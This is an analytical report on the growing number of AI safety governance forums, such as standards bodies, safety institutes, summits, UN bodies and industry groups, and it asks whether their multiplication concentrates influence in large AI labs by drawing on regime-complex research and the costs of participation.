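# The growing number of AI safety governance forums and who can take part in them

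## The forums of AI safety governance and their entry rules

AI safety governance means making rules, technical standards, tests and commitments to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. No single authority does this for the whole world. Governments pass laws at home, and many loosely connected committees, institutes, summits and associations write standards, examine AI models, negotiate declarations or exchange views. Some are new groups inside old organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which began in 1865 as a telegraph body. Others met for the first time in 2026.

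In this report, a forum is any standing body or recurring meeting where people discuss or make rules, standards, tests or commitments on AI. Examples include a subcommittee that drafts technical standards and a yearly summit of presidents and chief executives. The term excludes one-off conferences. It also excludes parliaments, because AI is only one of the many things they deal with.

"Safety" is harder to define. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, found two usages when it mapped the field in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023). The organizers of the United Kingdom's 2023 summit meant the risk of advanced systems escaping human control, while the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, meant existing harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The same meetings tend to cover both, so anyone who wants to know where AI safety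 is discussed has to include both meanings.

### Four levels of taking part

An organization can take part in a forum at four levels. Access is the right to attend, and presence is actually attending. An organization has voice when other participants hear and consider what it says, and influence when it changes the outcome.

A committee drafting a standard for testing chatbots that children use might have rules that let a consumer group with five employees join. The group then has access. It has presence if it can spare one employee for three days and pay for her train and hotel. At the meeting, she might propose that testers simulate conversations lasting several hours, because short ones miss the worst failures. If the chair lets her speak and the engineers debate the idea, the group has voice. It has influence only if the final standard includes long conversations and would not have included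 them without her. This last condition is hard to check because nobody can see the standard the committee would have written in her absence.

In real cases, too, people can reach one level without reaching another. In 2023 the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, drew up guiding principles for companies that develop advanced AI, and the EU and the United States invited outsiders to comment. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the finished principles came out three working days after the last deadline. Those who sent comments had access and, formally, presence, but it is doubtful that anyone had time to consider what they wrote.

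### Five kinds of forum

As of December 2026 the forums fall into five kinds, and the entry rules differ mainly by kind.

Standards bodies write technical documents that describe an agreed way of doing something, such as managing the risks of an AI system. The main international one for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee shared by the standards organizations ISO and IEC. It works on basic terms, data, trustworthiness and applications, according to an overview by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are countries, represented by their national standards bodies, so a company or charity normally takes part by joining a committee in its own country. Outsiders also cannot follow the drafting closely, because working documents require a user account, according to the subcommittee's page at ISO.

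The European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Some of these are to be harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21 approved its first standard in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a policy dialogue counted this approval among the summer's "wins".

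AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Outsiders have no general right to take part, but companies can do so by agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the latest of these for tests before release. The institutes also have an international network, made up of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 its members met in Seoul alongside industry leaders and civil society organizations (non-profit groups such as consumer, rights and labor organizations, apart from academia and business), according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The consortium around the American institute is more open,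 and was accepting new member organizations in May 2026, as the US standards federation ANSI reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

The host government of each summit decides whom to invite. The main series of summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Each host sets its own theme and entry rules, so an invitation to one summit doesn't guarantee an invitation to the next.

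In the UN and other intergovernmental bodies, states are the members and everyone else has a lesser status. Companies, civil society and academics followed the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty as observers, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a multistakeholder forum, where companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments.

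Industry forums choose their own members. The Frontier Model Forum consists of companies that build the most capable models, while the Partnership on AI also admits non-profits and universities.

| Kind | Forum (founding year) | Who may enter | What it produces | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | SC 42 (2017) | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint; liaison organizations | International standards | No, unless a law or contract adopts them |
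| | JTC 21 (2021) | Experts whom European national standards bodies appoint; liaison organizations | European standards for the AI Act | Use is voluntary, but a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance |
| Safety institutes | UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Government staff; companies by agreement | Model tests, research | No |
| | International network of institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU; others by invitation | Shared test methods | No |
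| | NIST AI Consortium, US (2024) | Organizations that apply and that NIST accepts | Work on measurement and testing | No |
| Summits | AI summit series (2023) | Guests of the host government | Declarations, company pledges | No |
| | G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | G7 governments and the EU | Code of conduct, reporting framework | No |
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | Council of Europe Committee on AI (2022) | States; companies, civil society and academics as observers | A treaty | Yes, states that ratify it |
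| | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | All 193 UN member states, with companies, civil society and experts | Exchange of views | No |
| | World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Any state; non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers | Training, research and industrial cooperation | It has made no rules on AI so far |
| Industry forums | Partnership on AI (2016) | Companies, non-profits and universities that it admits | Voluntary guidance | No |
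| | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Companies that build the most capable models and meet its criteria | Safety research, shared practices | No |

A few new forums belong to more than one kind. In July 2026 the ITU, the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN agency heads and technology executives. It is formally a UN initiative, but its membership makes it partly an industry forum. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that began in December 2025, falls outside the definition because it deals with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, though officials who follow AI safety for a small government may well have to follow it too.

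### Whether forums are multiplying

The argument that more forums concentrate influence in large AI companies has five premises, P1 to P5. P1, the simplest, is that the number of forums is growing. People who work in the field usually take this for granted, but it is worth checking because forums also merge, close and change their names.

In a rough sample of sixteen well-known forums founded since 2017, twelve are less than four years old. The first four took six years to appear. SC 42 was followed by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments with expert working groups, in 2020, JTC 21 in 2021 and the Council of Europe's Committee on AI in 2022. An ad hoc committee had started exploring a treaty in 2019, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. Six more forums began in 2023: the British and American safety institutes, the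 summit series, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the Frontier Model Forum and the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The network of institutes and the American consortium date from 2024. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the AI for Good Global Commission and the World AI Cooperation Organization followed in July 2026.

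Fourteen of the sixteen forums remain. The UN advisory body had a 12-month term from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and it finished its work. The Global Partnership on AI merged in 2024 with the AI work of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich market economies.

Renamings are more common, and a renamed body can be mistaken for a new one. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American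 consortium dropped its old name in May 2026. All four changes removed the word "safety", so anyone who searches for forums by that word will now miss some of the most important ones.

This tally somewhat overstates the support for P1, because a forum that started in 2018 and ended by 2021 is less likely to be listed than one that was in the news last summer. But broader surveys also support P1. Global Partners Digital found more than 50 active international initiatives in 2023, run by nearly as many bodies, almost a quarter of them in the UN system. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described "dozens of forums" and a sharp acceleration since 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Global Partners Digital also expected some forums to consolidate as time and money ran short, but there is little sign of this yet apart from the Global Partnership's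 merger into the OECD.

Work can also increase within existing forums. By the advisory body's count, the same four standards organizations (the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE) had adopted three AI standards by 2018, 32 by 2021 and 117 by the middle of 2024. For a group that wants to follow AI standards, this growth matters about as much as a new summit does.

P1 looks much weaker if one counts only forums that decide something. Of the sixteen, only two write texts that can have direct legal effect: JTC 21, through harmonised standards, and the Council of Europe's committee, through its treaty. Both predate 2023. The twelve newer forums test models, collect pledges, advise, plan cooperation or talk. The Scientific Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicize its evidence. Global Partners Digital likewise found that only two of the 50-odd initiatives of 2023,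 the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act, sought binding rules across borders. The Act has since created EU bodies with legal tasks, which the tally leaves out, so the contrast is less stark than two out of sixteen suggests.

Ignoring a forum can be harmful even if it has no binding powers, because companies can act on a voluntary code years before any law arrives, and lawmakers may borrow from it later. The new forums also depend on one another. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies pledged to study how people use AI and to test models in more languages. They are expected to report their progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima framework, according to a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. Anyone checking whether companies have kept a pledge made at one forum therefore has to follow another.

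Some of the growth may be temporary. The Scientific Panel has a three-year term, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Which countries belong

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published the best-known measurement of which governments take part in AI governance forums. It covered seven initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the group that drafted the Council of Europe treaty (2022–2024), a G7 ministers' statement (2023) and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough by itself.

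Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were parties to all seven initiatives and 118 were parties to none. Two had joined six initiatives, five had joined five, seven had joined four, ten had joined three, 23 had joined two and 21 had joined one. All 29 states in the UN's Western group and 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European group had joined at least one initiative, but 25 of 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 48 of 54 in Africa had joined none.

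The count of 118 countries that endorsed none of the seven texts is more reliable than the count of seven that endorsed them all. Those seven are the G7 countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have qualified, because one of the texts came from the G7 itself. With a different choice of initiatives, the top group might have been larger. The 118 is more reliable because a single endorsement was enough to keep a country out of that group, and the OECD's principles are open to countries outside the OECD. Some of the 118 have an AI industry, and nine ranked among the top 60 AI nations, according to slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

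Participation has widened since then. The South Centre reports that 92 countries had signed the New Delhi summit's declaration by March 2026. Only 75 countries had been in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if all 92 are UN members, at least 17 of them had been in none. The Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members. Even so, the South Centre complains that the number of forums, with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches, has marginalized developing countries' priorities.

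The largest addition is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not yet fully operational. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Any state may join, a Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. SESEC lists eight more countries that had joined by early August, bringing the total to 37. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to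 World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The *Beijing Daily* (北京日报, 2026) published the text of the decision, dated 6 November.

WAICO has brought in countries that the earlier initiatives missed. The advisory body counted only six African states in those initiatives, and SESEC's list has 13 African members, so at least seven are new to this kind of group. By the same calculation, at least five members from Asia and the Pacific are also new. Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues recorded a week after the signing saw "few African participants" and more of an optics exercise than clear commitments. According to the list, however, ten of the 29 original signatories were African. The criticism about commitments is hard to dispute while the organization is still preparing to open.

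No G7 country belongs to WAICO, and Kenya is the only country on SESEC's list that is also in the network of safety institutes. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralistic or will spread Chinese-led standards. WAICO's founding agreement provides observer status for states and intergovernmental organizations, but SESEC's account mentions no such status for companies or civil society.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Membership counts cover only the countries. "Large labs" here means the few companies that build the most capable AI models, together with the technology groups that own or host them. Does influence become concentrated in the large labs as AI safety governance spreads over more forums?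 If so, is the number of forums the cause, or would the same companies have the most influence in a single forum too?

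## Whether many overlapping institutions favor the strong or the weak

Scholars of trade, refugees and the environment were asking what happens when several institutions deal with the same problem before AI governance spread across dozens of forums. Their central concept is the regime complex, a term Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined in 2004 for "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) builds on this definition.

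The lack of a hierarchy among international institutions matters most. A court or parliament can usually settle which of two conflicting rules applies within a country, but often nobody can do so between countries. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) identifies this as the difference between international and domestic overlap. The UN Charter claims supremacy over other treaties, while the EU's Court of Justice puts EU law and human rights above conflicting international law. These claims are incompatible, so each remains open to dispute.

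It is hard to say whether the international network of AI safety institutes belongs to a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala count institutions that claim some authority over the issue, and they note that networks of national regulators who swap information and good practice usually claim none. Taken alone, the institutes' network looks like one of these, because it develops shared test methods that bind nobody. It still becomes part of a regime complex once its methods compete with those of a standards body such as SC 42. If the two recommended different ways of testing the same model, nobody would have the authority to say which to follow.

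Three related terms differ in meaning from "regime complex." Crowding refers only to the number of forums, so it applies even to twenty forums that handle twenty separate questions and have no overlap on which to conflict. Lawyers use fragmentation to mean overlapping rules that leave it unclear what the law requires. A regime complex often has this effect, though Alter and Meunier observe that states clear up the confusion when they want the same thing and leave it in place when they don't. Polycentric governance means that many centers make decisions independently on a shared problem, as towns and water districts do around one river basin. A court may stand above all of them, so a polycentric system can have the hierarchy that a regime complex lacks.

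Without a hierarchy among institutions, a government that dislikes one institution's decision can seek a different decision elsewhere. In forum shopping, it chooses the forum most likely to give the decision it wants. Some governments, for example, have invited the election observers they expected to judge them most favorably. Regime shifting is a more ambitious strategy of moving rule-making to other forums to change the wider body of rules. According to a study by Alexander Betts that Alter and Meunier summarize, European states set up separate talks on migration and on people displaced within their own countries, and used them to keep potential refugees from reaching Europe, where international law would have protected them. Strategic inconsistency means deliberately creating a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another, so that a government can choose which to follow. Developing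 countries tried this by promoting interpretations of intellectual property that conflicted with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Strong and weak states both use these strategies, then. Scholars disagree about who gains more from them.

### Drezner's case that more institutions favor the powerful

The best-known argument that many overlapping institutions favor the strong comes from the political scientist Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*. It starts from an older idea, that international institutions give weak states some protection. A shared set of rules provides a focal point, an obvious solution around which everyone's expectations converge. When all governments know the rules, they can also see who breaks them, so even a great power damages its reputation by doing so. In 2003, for example, the United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel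 after the WTO ruled against them, although dropping them was likely to hurt President Bush's re-election campaign.

A first institution therefore makes outcomes depend less on power and more on rules. Drezner argued that adding more institutions eventually reverses this, so the influence of rules rises, peaks and then declines as institutions multiply. By his count, the number of international bodies, conferences and multilateral treaties grew from 2,906 in 1981 to 4,916 in 2003.

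He gave four reasons for the decline. The first is that focal points lose their force when there are many of them. Every government then looks for the forum that suits it, but a powerful government can also create a new forum, set its agenda and punish those who ignore its decisions. For instance, the United States and the EU have put human rights clauses into their trade agreements, and the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton found that these clauses affected governments' conduct more than UN human rights treaties did. Each power also chose which rights to press for based on its domestic politics, and their choices differed.

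Overlap also makes rule-breaking harder to recognize. When the United States and the EU disagreed over genetically modified food, the United States relied on WTO rules, which require scientific proof that a product is unsafe. The EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which allows governments to act out of precaution. Each side could say that it was obeying international law.

Drezner's third reason is that conflicting rules weaken the sense that any of them is binding. When two treaties of equal rank conflict, legal argument ends in stalemate, and the side that can better enforce its own reading has the advantage. He gives the example of Antigua and Barbuda, which won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but had few ways of making the United States comply. This example is weaker support than it seems, because the ruling was clear and came from a single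 forum. Antigua and Barbuda would have been just as helpless without any overlap.

The last reason is the most relevant to AI. More institutions mean more legal and technical rules, and states need specialists to understand them and see where they conflict. A great power with a large bureaucracy can easily afford these specialists, but a small state may not have any. It can hire a Western law firm, but Drezner says it will then be short of money instead of skilled people.

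Powerful states might still face friction when they try to switch forums, which Drezner called "viscosity", a word he borrowed from physics. He considered several possible sources of it. He argued that states can find legitimacy outside bodies to which nearly every state belongs. Such bodies seem to have a better right to make rules than small clubs do, but expertise, past success and the members' power also confer legitimacy. When the United States bombed Serbia in 1999 with the backing of NATO instead of the UN Security Council, it lost little legitimacy in his view. Formal legal status doesn't hold states back much either. The G7 countries moved the writing of some financial standards to small, informal bodies, then got the International Monetary Fund, which has a far larger membership, to check whether countries followed them.

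### One dispute over drug patents, read in two ways

Drezner tested his argument on a case where he expected it to do badly. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, obliges members to protect patents, including those on medicines. The WTO also had the most powerful dispute settlement procedure in international politics, and the cause of affordable medicine carried unusual moral weight. Friction should therefore have been more likely to hold great powers in place here than in other cases.

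At the WTO's November 2001 meeting in Doha, Qatar, developing countries and allied non-profit groups wanted a public health exception to the patent rules that covered any illness. The United States wanted an exception only for poor countries struck by epidemics, and the European Commission took a similar position. The developing countries won, and all members agreed in the Doha Declaration that the patent rules should not keep governments from protecting public health.

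The great powers gave in because moving the issue to another forum would have done them too much harm at the time. A WTO meeting in Seattle had failed in 1999, and after the attacks of September 11 the United States badly wanted to show leadership by launching a new round of trade talks. Developing countries made clear that they would not agree to a round without a concession on medicines. The Americans and Europeans had also moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO less than a decade earlier, and moving it again so soon would have damaged an institution in which they had invested a great deal.

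Once the round had begun, this pressure eased. The United States and the EU wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with one or a few countries at a time. All eleven American agreements that Drezner lists, negotiated between 2000 and 2006, protect drug makers' test data. Such clauses stop other companies, for some years, from relying on the original maker's trials to get a generic copy approved. About 90 non-profit groups protested to the American trade representative in 2004. Drezner conceded that the outcome was only second best for the great powers, which would have preferred no declaration at all, but they had recovered much of what they gave up at Doha.

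The legal scholar Laurence Helfer drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same dispute. In Alter and Meunier's account of his argument, developing countries had lost at the WTO, so they turned to bodies with other priorities, such as the World Health Organization, and encouraged them to take a position on the balance between patents and public health. They then brought the resulting statements and rules back to the WTO and negotiated to have exceptions written into the global rules. The patent agreement did not change fundamentally, but developing countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent interests wanted. This helped them resist some of the American pressure for stricter bilateral agreements.

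The two accounts disagree mainly about where to start measuring. Drezner found that developing countries lost ground from the high point of November 2001, while Helfer found that they gained some relative to the original patent agreement of the 1990s.

Neither account shows that the number of forums was decisive. A bilateral trade agreement needs only two governments, so the United States could have pressed small countries for stricter patents even if the World Health Organization had never existed. The developing countries' success also depended on leverage and expertise, which extra forums do not supply. At Doha they could block a trade round that the great powers wanted, and the legal scholar Frederick Abbott assisted them in the patent negotiations through the Quaker United Nations Office. Abbott later judged that they had become much more effective negotiators in Geneva but had not yet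 found a way to counter American forum switching.

Alter and Meunier considered this dispute alongside studies of trade, human rights, military security, refugees and election monitoring. They found that overlap sometimes helped powerful states and sometimes helped weaker ones or non-profit groups. Several election monitoring organizations, for example, could bring more resources than one and avoid deadlock in any single body. But they also competed for visibility, so they crowded into capital cities, where the journalists were, and neglected the countryside. Alter and Meunier add that overlap matters little when governments agree, because they then make the rules consistent.

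Alter and Meunier's remarks on expertise are more useful for AI than the overall verdict. When nobody can keep track of everything, governments rely on people who can explain it, such as lawyers, technical experts and non-profit groups. This could give a small organization with good information influence out of proportion to its budget. It could also favor those who can pay for advice. Following a suggestion by Drezner, Alter and Meunier mention rich states, firms with expensive lawyers and well-organized activists. They also point out that the same official often handles several forums, so specialists keep meeting one another. Such small groups build trust but can shut others out, so giving outside organizations more access might mainly help those that already have connections. Alter and Meunier offer this as a possibility to study and had no data on how often it happens.

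Drezner himself had become more cautious by then. In *The power and peril of international regime complexity* (Drezner, 2009), he acknowledged that some of the supposed effects contradict one another and that the consequences for powerful actors remain open to debate. He still listed the unequal distribution of legal and technical expertise among the factors that can make institutions matter less.

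### What later studies measured

The early debate relied heavily on individual cases, and each side could find some that supported its view. Alter and Raustiala reviewed some 15 years of research and also found that overlapping institutions don't consistently favor the strong or the weak. Wealthy states can send delegations to more meetings, hire better lawyers, and threaten to abandon a forum that refuses their demands. But some studies found that international civil servants gain more ways to get around obstruction by governments, and that non-state actors can become skilled at working across institutions.

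Their review also suggests that new forums can help weaker actors as well as burden them. Stakeholders sometimes create a forum because nobody listens to them in the existing ones, and rising powers do so because older institutions reserve special roles for the United States and its European allies. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a counterweight to such institutions. WAICO, which China proposed, may be a similar case in AI. It gives a health ministry in one of WAICO's African member countries another forum to follow, but it may also be the first one where that country's government has a seat.

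Few scholars have tested the effects of overlap statistically. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether overlapping institutions make governments change their policies more or less than a single institution does. His answer depends on whether the institutions are interchangeable, and a model shows why. Suppose 100 states have policies spread evenly along a scale from 0 (lax) to 1 (strict). One institution sets a standard of 0.6 and rewards any state that meets it, say with a loan. States will move up to 0.2 along the scale to get it. The 20 states between 0.4 and 0.6 tighten their policies to qualify. States above 0.6 already qualify, and those below 0.4 would have to move further than the loan is worth to them.

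Now a second institution offers the same loan but requires a standard of only 0.1. The 20 states no longer change, because they already qualify for the second institution's loan. Only the ten states below 0.1 tighten their policies. In Pratt's model, adding interchangeable institutions may reduce the total amount of change and can never increase it. A stricter institution can still prompt change if it also offers a larger reward. An election observer with high standards, for example, gives a more convincing sign that a vote was fair, so some governments will try to satisfy that observer even when a lenient one is available.

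Pratt then compared election monitoring, where strictness adds value, with development banks, where a loan finances the same project whoever lends the money. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in states that gained access to a new institution with the change in similar states that did not. He concentrated on weaker states to reduce the chance that the states he studied had created the institutions to suit themselves.

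| | Election monitoring | Development banks |
|---|---|---|
| Observations after matching (one per state and year) | 1,901 | 796 |
| Outcome measured | How open, regular and competitive the choice of leaders is, from 1 to 8 | Quality of economic regulation, from −2.65 to 2.26 |
| What Pratt expected from a new institution | Improvement | No effect, or a decline |
| Estimated effect of a new institution | +0.25 points, statistically significant | +0.04 points, not significant |
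| Effect in standard deviations | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The results fit the model but support it only modestly. The effect on elections is small. For the banks, Pratt predicted either no effect or a negative one, so finding no clear effect is weak evidence for the model. The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt 2023), replaced the banks with schemes that certify forest projects for carbon offsets and came to the same conclusion.

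These tests measure how far governments changed their policies, not who shaped the rules, but they do suggest how AI companies might behave. A company that earns the same public credit for signing any code of conduct has a reason to sign the laxest one. It has a reason to meet a strict standard if doing so brings an extra benefit, such as the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard in the EU.

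Amandine Orsini's research on environmental politics is closer to the question about AI because it deals with organizations other than states. *Multi-Forum Non-State Actors* (Orsini 2013) uses statistics, network analysis and interviews to compare organizations active in several forums with those active in only one, in negotiations on forests and on access to genetic resources. The organizations in several forums had considerable money, staff and ideas, and stayed involved for a long time. This gave them greater access to the negotiations, and some could become central players. Some used their position to connect the forums, while others played the forums off against one another.

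Orsini (2017), in *The negotiation burden of institutional interactions*, measured the burden of taking part in forest negotiations. In a single forum the burden was insignificant, and organizations took part mainly because they had a political interest in the subject. Across several forums the burden was significant, and taking part required a certain level of material and organizational resources. These findings match the worry about AI forums almost exactly, but non-governmental organizations were dominant relative to business groups in the forest forums.

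Orsini's finding suggests that a growing number of forums filters out organizations with few resources, whether or not they are companies. In forest politics, enough environmental groups had the resources to take part. AI may differ, since the gap between an AI company and a digital rights group is probably wider than the one between a timber association and a large conservation group. Companies may also have more reason to attend when the rules apply directly to their main product. Both points concern the balance of resources in a particular field, which the number of forums alone does not determine.

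### The debate over centralizing AI governance

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this research to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which drew on the history of other international regimes. They argued that a central body would have more political weight and be more efficient. With many separate institutions, governments have to spread their money and staff across them, which limits poorer participants most. The drawbacks they identified were the risk that a central institution would be slow and brittle, and the difficulty of getting many countries to join a body with strict rules. They thought forum shopping didn't favor either side of the argument, because a good central body could deter it but it can also be useful. They concluded that a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of issues could help, but a badly designed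 one that nobody could later change might be worse than fragmentation.

Others have argued for a distributed system. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected a regime complex because AI raises too many different problems for one institution to handle. In *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution recommended a network of cooperating forums because it can adapt more easily as the technology changes. Research on other fields partly supports them. Alter and Raustiala report that regime complexes can allow experiments, bring in new resources and make progress on parts of a problem when governments cannot agree on the whole.

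The two sides are partly answering different questions. The case for a distributed system is mainly about speed, expertise and what is politically possible. A network could do well on all of these and still be one that only rich organizations can follow. The case for centralizing addresses the cost to poorer participants, but saving money on travel and staff would not necessarily give them more say. That would depend on how the central body makes its decisions.

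Some arrangements fall in between, such as peacekeeping. Many regional organizations overlap in this field, but they depend on UN resources and mostly prefer to act under the UN's legal authority, which limits conflicts among them. The AI forums currently have no comparable central institution.

### When the strong actor is a company

Drezner's theory was designed for states, and two of his four reasons depend on powers that companies lack. A company cannot sign a treaty or impose trade sanctions. It is also subject to national courts and parliaments, while countries have no comparable authority above them. An AI company that sells in the EU may prefer the G7's voluntary code to the AI Act, but it must still comply with the Act.

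Companies have substitutes for some of these powers. They can found their own forums, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum did. They can also work through governments. Drug makers could not sign trade agreements, but American negotiators put protection for the companies' test data into one agreement after another. AI companies also control access to their models, which other participants need. Where a safety institute tests models by agreement, a company that refuses access leaves it with less to examine. This power is closer to that of the developing countries at Doha, which got their way because they could withhold consent, than to a great power's ability to punish.

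Drezner's other two reasons apply more easily to AI companies. A company criticized for ignoring one code can point to another that it follows. The advantage in expertise may even be greater for AI companies than for great powers. A small country in a patent dispute can hire a law firm if it can afford one, but nobody outside a company can sell detailed knowledge of a model the company has not released.

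On the other hand, a great power normally takes a single position in a negotiation, while the large labs are competitors that may want different things from a standard. For example, one company may already run the tests that the draft requires, while another would have to develop them. When the labs disagree, counting their delegates together overstates what any one lab can achieve.

### The argument in five premises

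In the argument that more AI governance forums favor the strong, "capacity" means the staff time, money, expertise, information and standing an organization needs to take part effectively.

- P1: Consequential forums are multiplying.
- P2: Each forum has a roughly fixed cost of taking part.
- P3: Large labs have far more capacity than other participants.
- P4: Capacity decides who is present where decisions are made.
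- P5: Presence brings influence.
- Conclusion: More forums concentrate influence in large labs.

The first three premises together imply that each new forum uses up a larger share of a small organization's capacity than of a large lab's. This difference leads to unequal attendance (P4), which leads to unequal influence (P5). Because the conclusion is about a change in influence, showing that large labs have the most influence today would not be enough to support it. They might have had just as much when there were four forums instead of fourteen.

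P1 includes the word "consequential", so counting forums is not enough to satisfy it. The newer forums in the sample above write nothing with direct legal effect, so they count only if their pledges, tests and advice change what companies or lawmakers do.

Orsini's forest research supports the step from P2 to P4, because resources mattered for taking part in several forums but not for taking part in just one. It also shows that the conclusion depends on P3, because business was not the better-represented side in that field. The patent dispute casts doubt on P5. Developing countries were WTO members both when they lost there and when they won, but the great powers needed their consent more when they won. Consumer groups on standards committees seldom have comparable leverage.

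The premises also treat each forum's decisions as separate. But forums borrow from one another, so an organization that gets its wording into one text may influence forums it never attends. The developing countries' work at the World Health Organization reached the WTO this way, although their own negotiators were there to raise it.

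## What it costs to take part, and how costs add up across forums

A group lacks access to a forum if the rules exclude it. A group that the rules admit may still lack capacity, meaning what it needs to take part effectively, such as someone to send. If more staff, money or knowledge would solve the problem, the group lacks capacity rather than access.

The drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty is hard to classify by this test because it involved problems of both access and capacity. Civil society organizations contributed freely to the committee that did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. The committee that then negotiated the text worked mostly in closed groups and reported the results in plenary sessions, where observers could only react. This was a problem of access, since a bigger budget would not have got these organizations into the closed groups. The deadlines were also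 strict, and organizations with few staff had little time to consult their partners before replying, a capacity problem that more staff would have eased.

This account comes from *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a study by students at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They contacted 17 organizations and interviewed six, all of which had followed both the treaty and the EU's AI Act from the start. The sample excludes groups that never managed to join, so the six described the costs faced by relatively well-placed participants.

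### Which costs recur in every forum

To take part in a forum, an organization needs staff time, money for fees and travel, visas, technical and procedural knowledge, language skills, access to documents, and continuity between meetings. It can use some of these in every forum once it has them, but it must provide the others again for each forum, so those add up as forums multiply.

Staff time is a recurring cost in every forum. JTC 21, the European standards committee, scheduled a three-day plenary in Turin for November 2024, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Between plenaries, participants read drafts, write comments and join calls. JTC 21's international counterpart, SC 42, had 35 standards under development at once, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024),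 so one person could follow only a few of them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that large companies can assign employees to this work full time much more easily than small businesses and public interest groups can. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions up to 80 hours a week for Big Tech staff, which is believable only as a total for several people.

Travel is also a recurring cost, as are visas for anyone who needs them. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports that high fares and strict visa rules keep groups from poorer countries away from the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue. Attending online saves the fare, but not every meeting allows it, and a poor connection or expensive mobile data can rule it out. Several people told Ki and colleagues that much of the useful discussion happens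 informally outside the sessions, where online participants can't join in.

Some forums charge membership fees. Digital Watch's *Enhancing CSO participation in global digital policy processes*, a record of a panel discussion, lists these fees as a barrier to participation. For international standards, the fee depends on the national standards body through which an organization joins.

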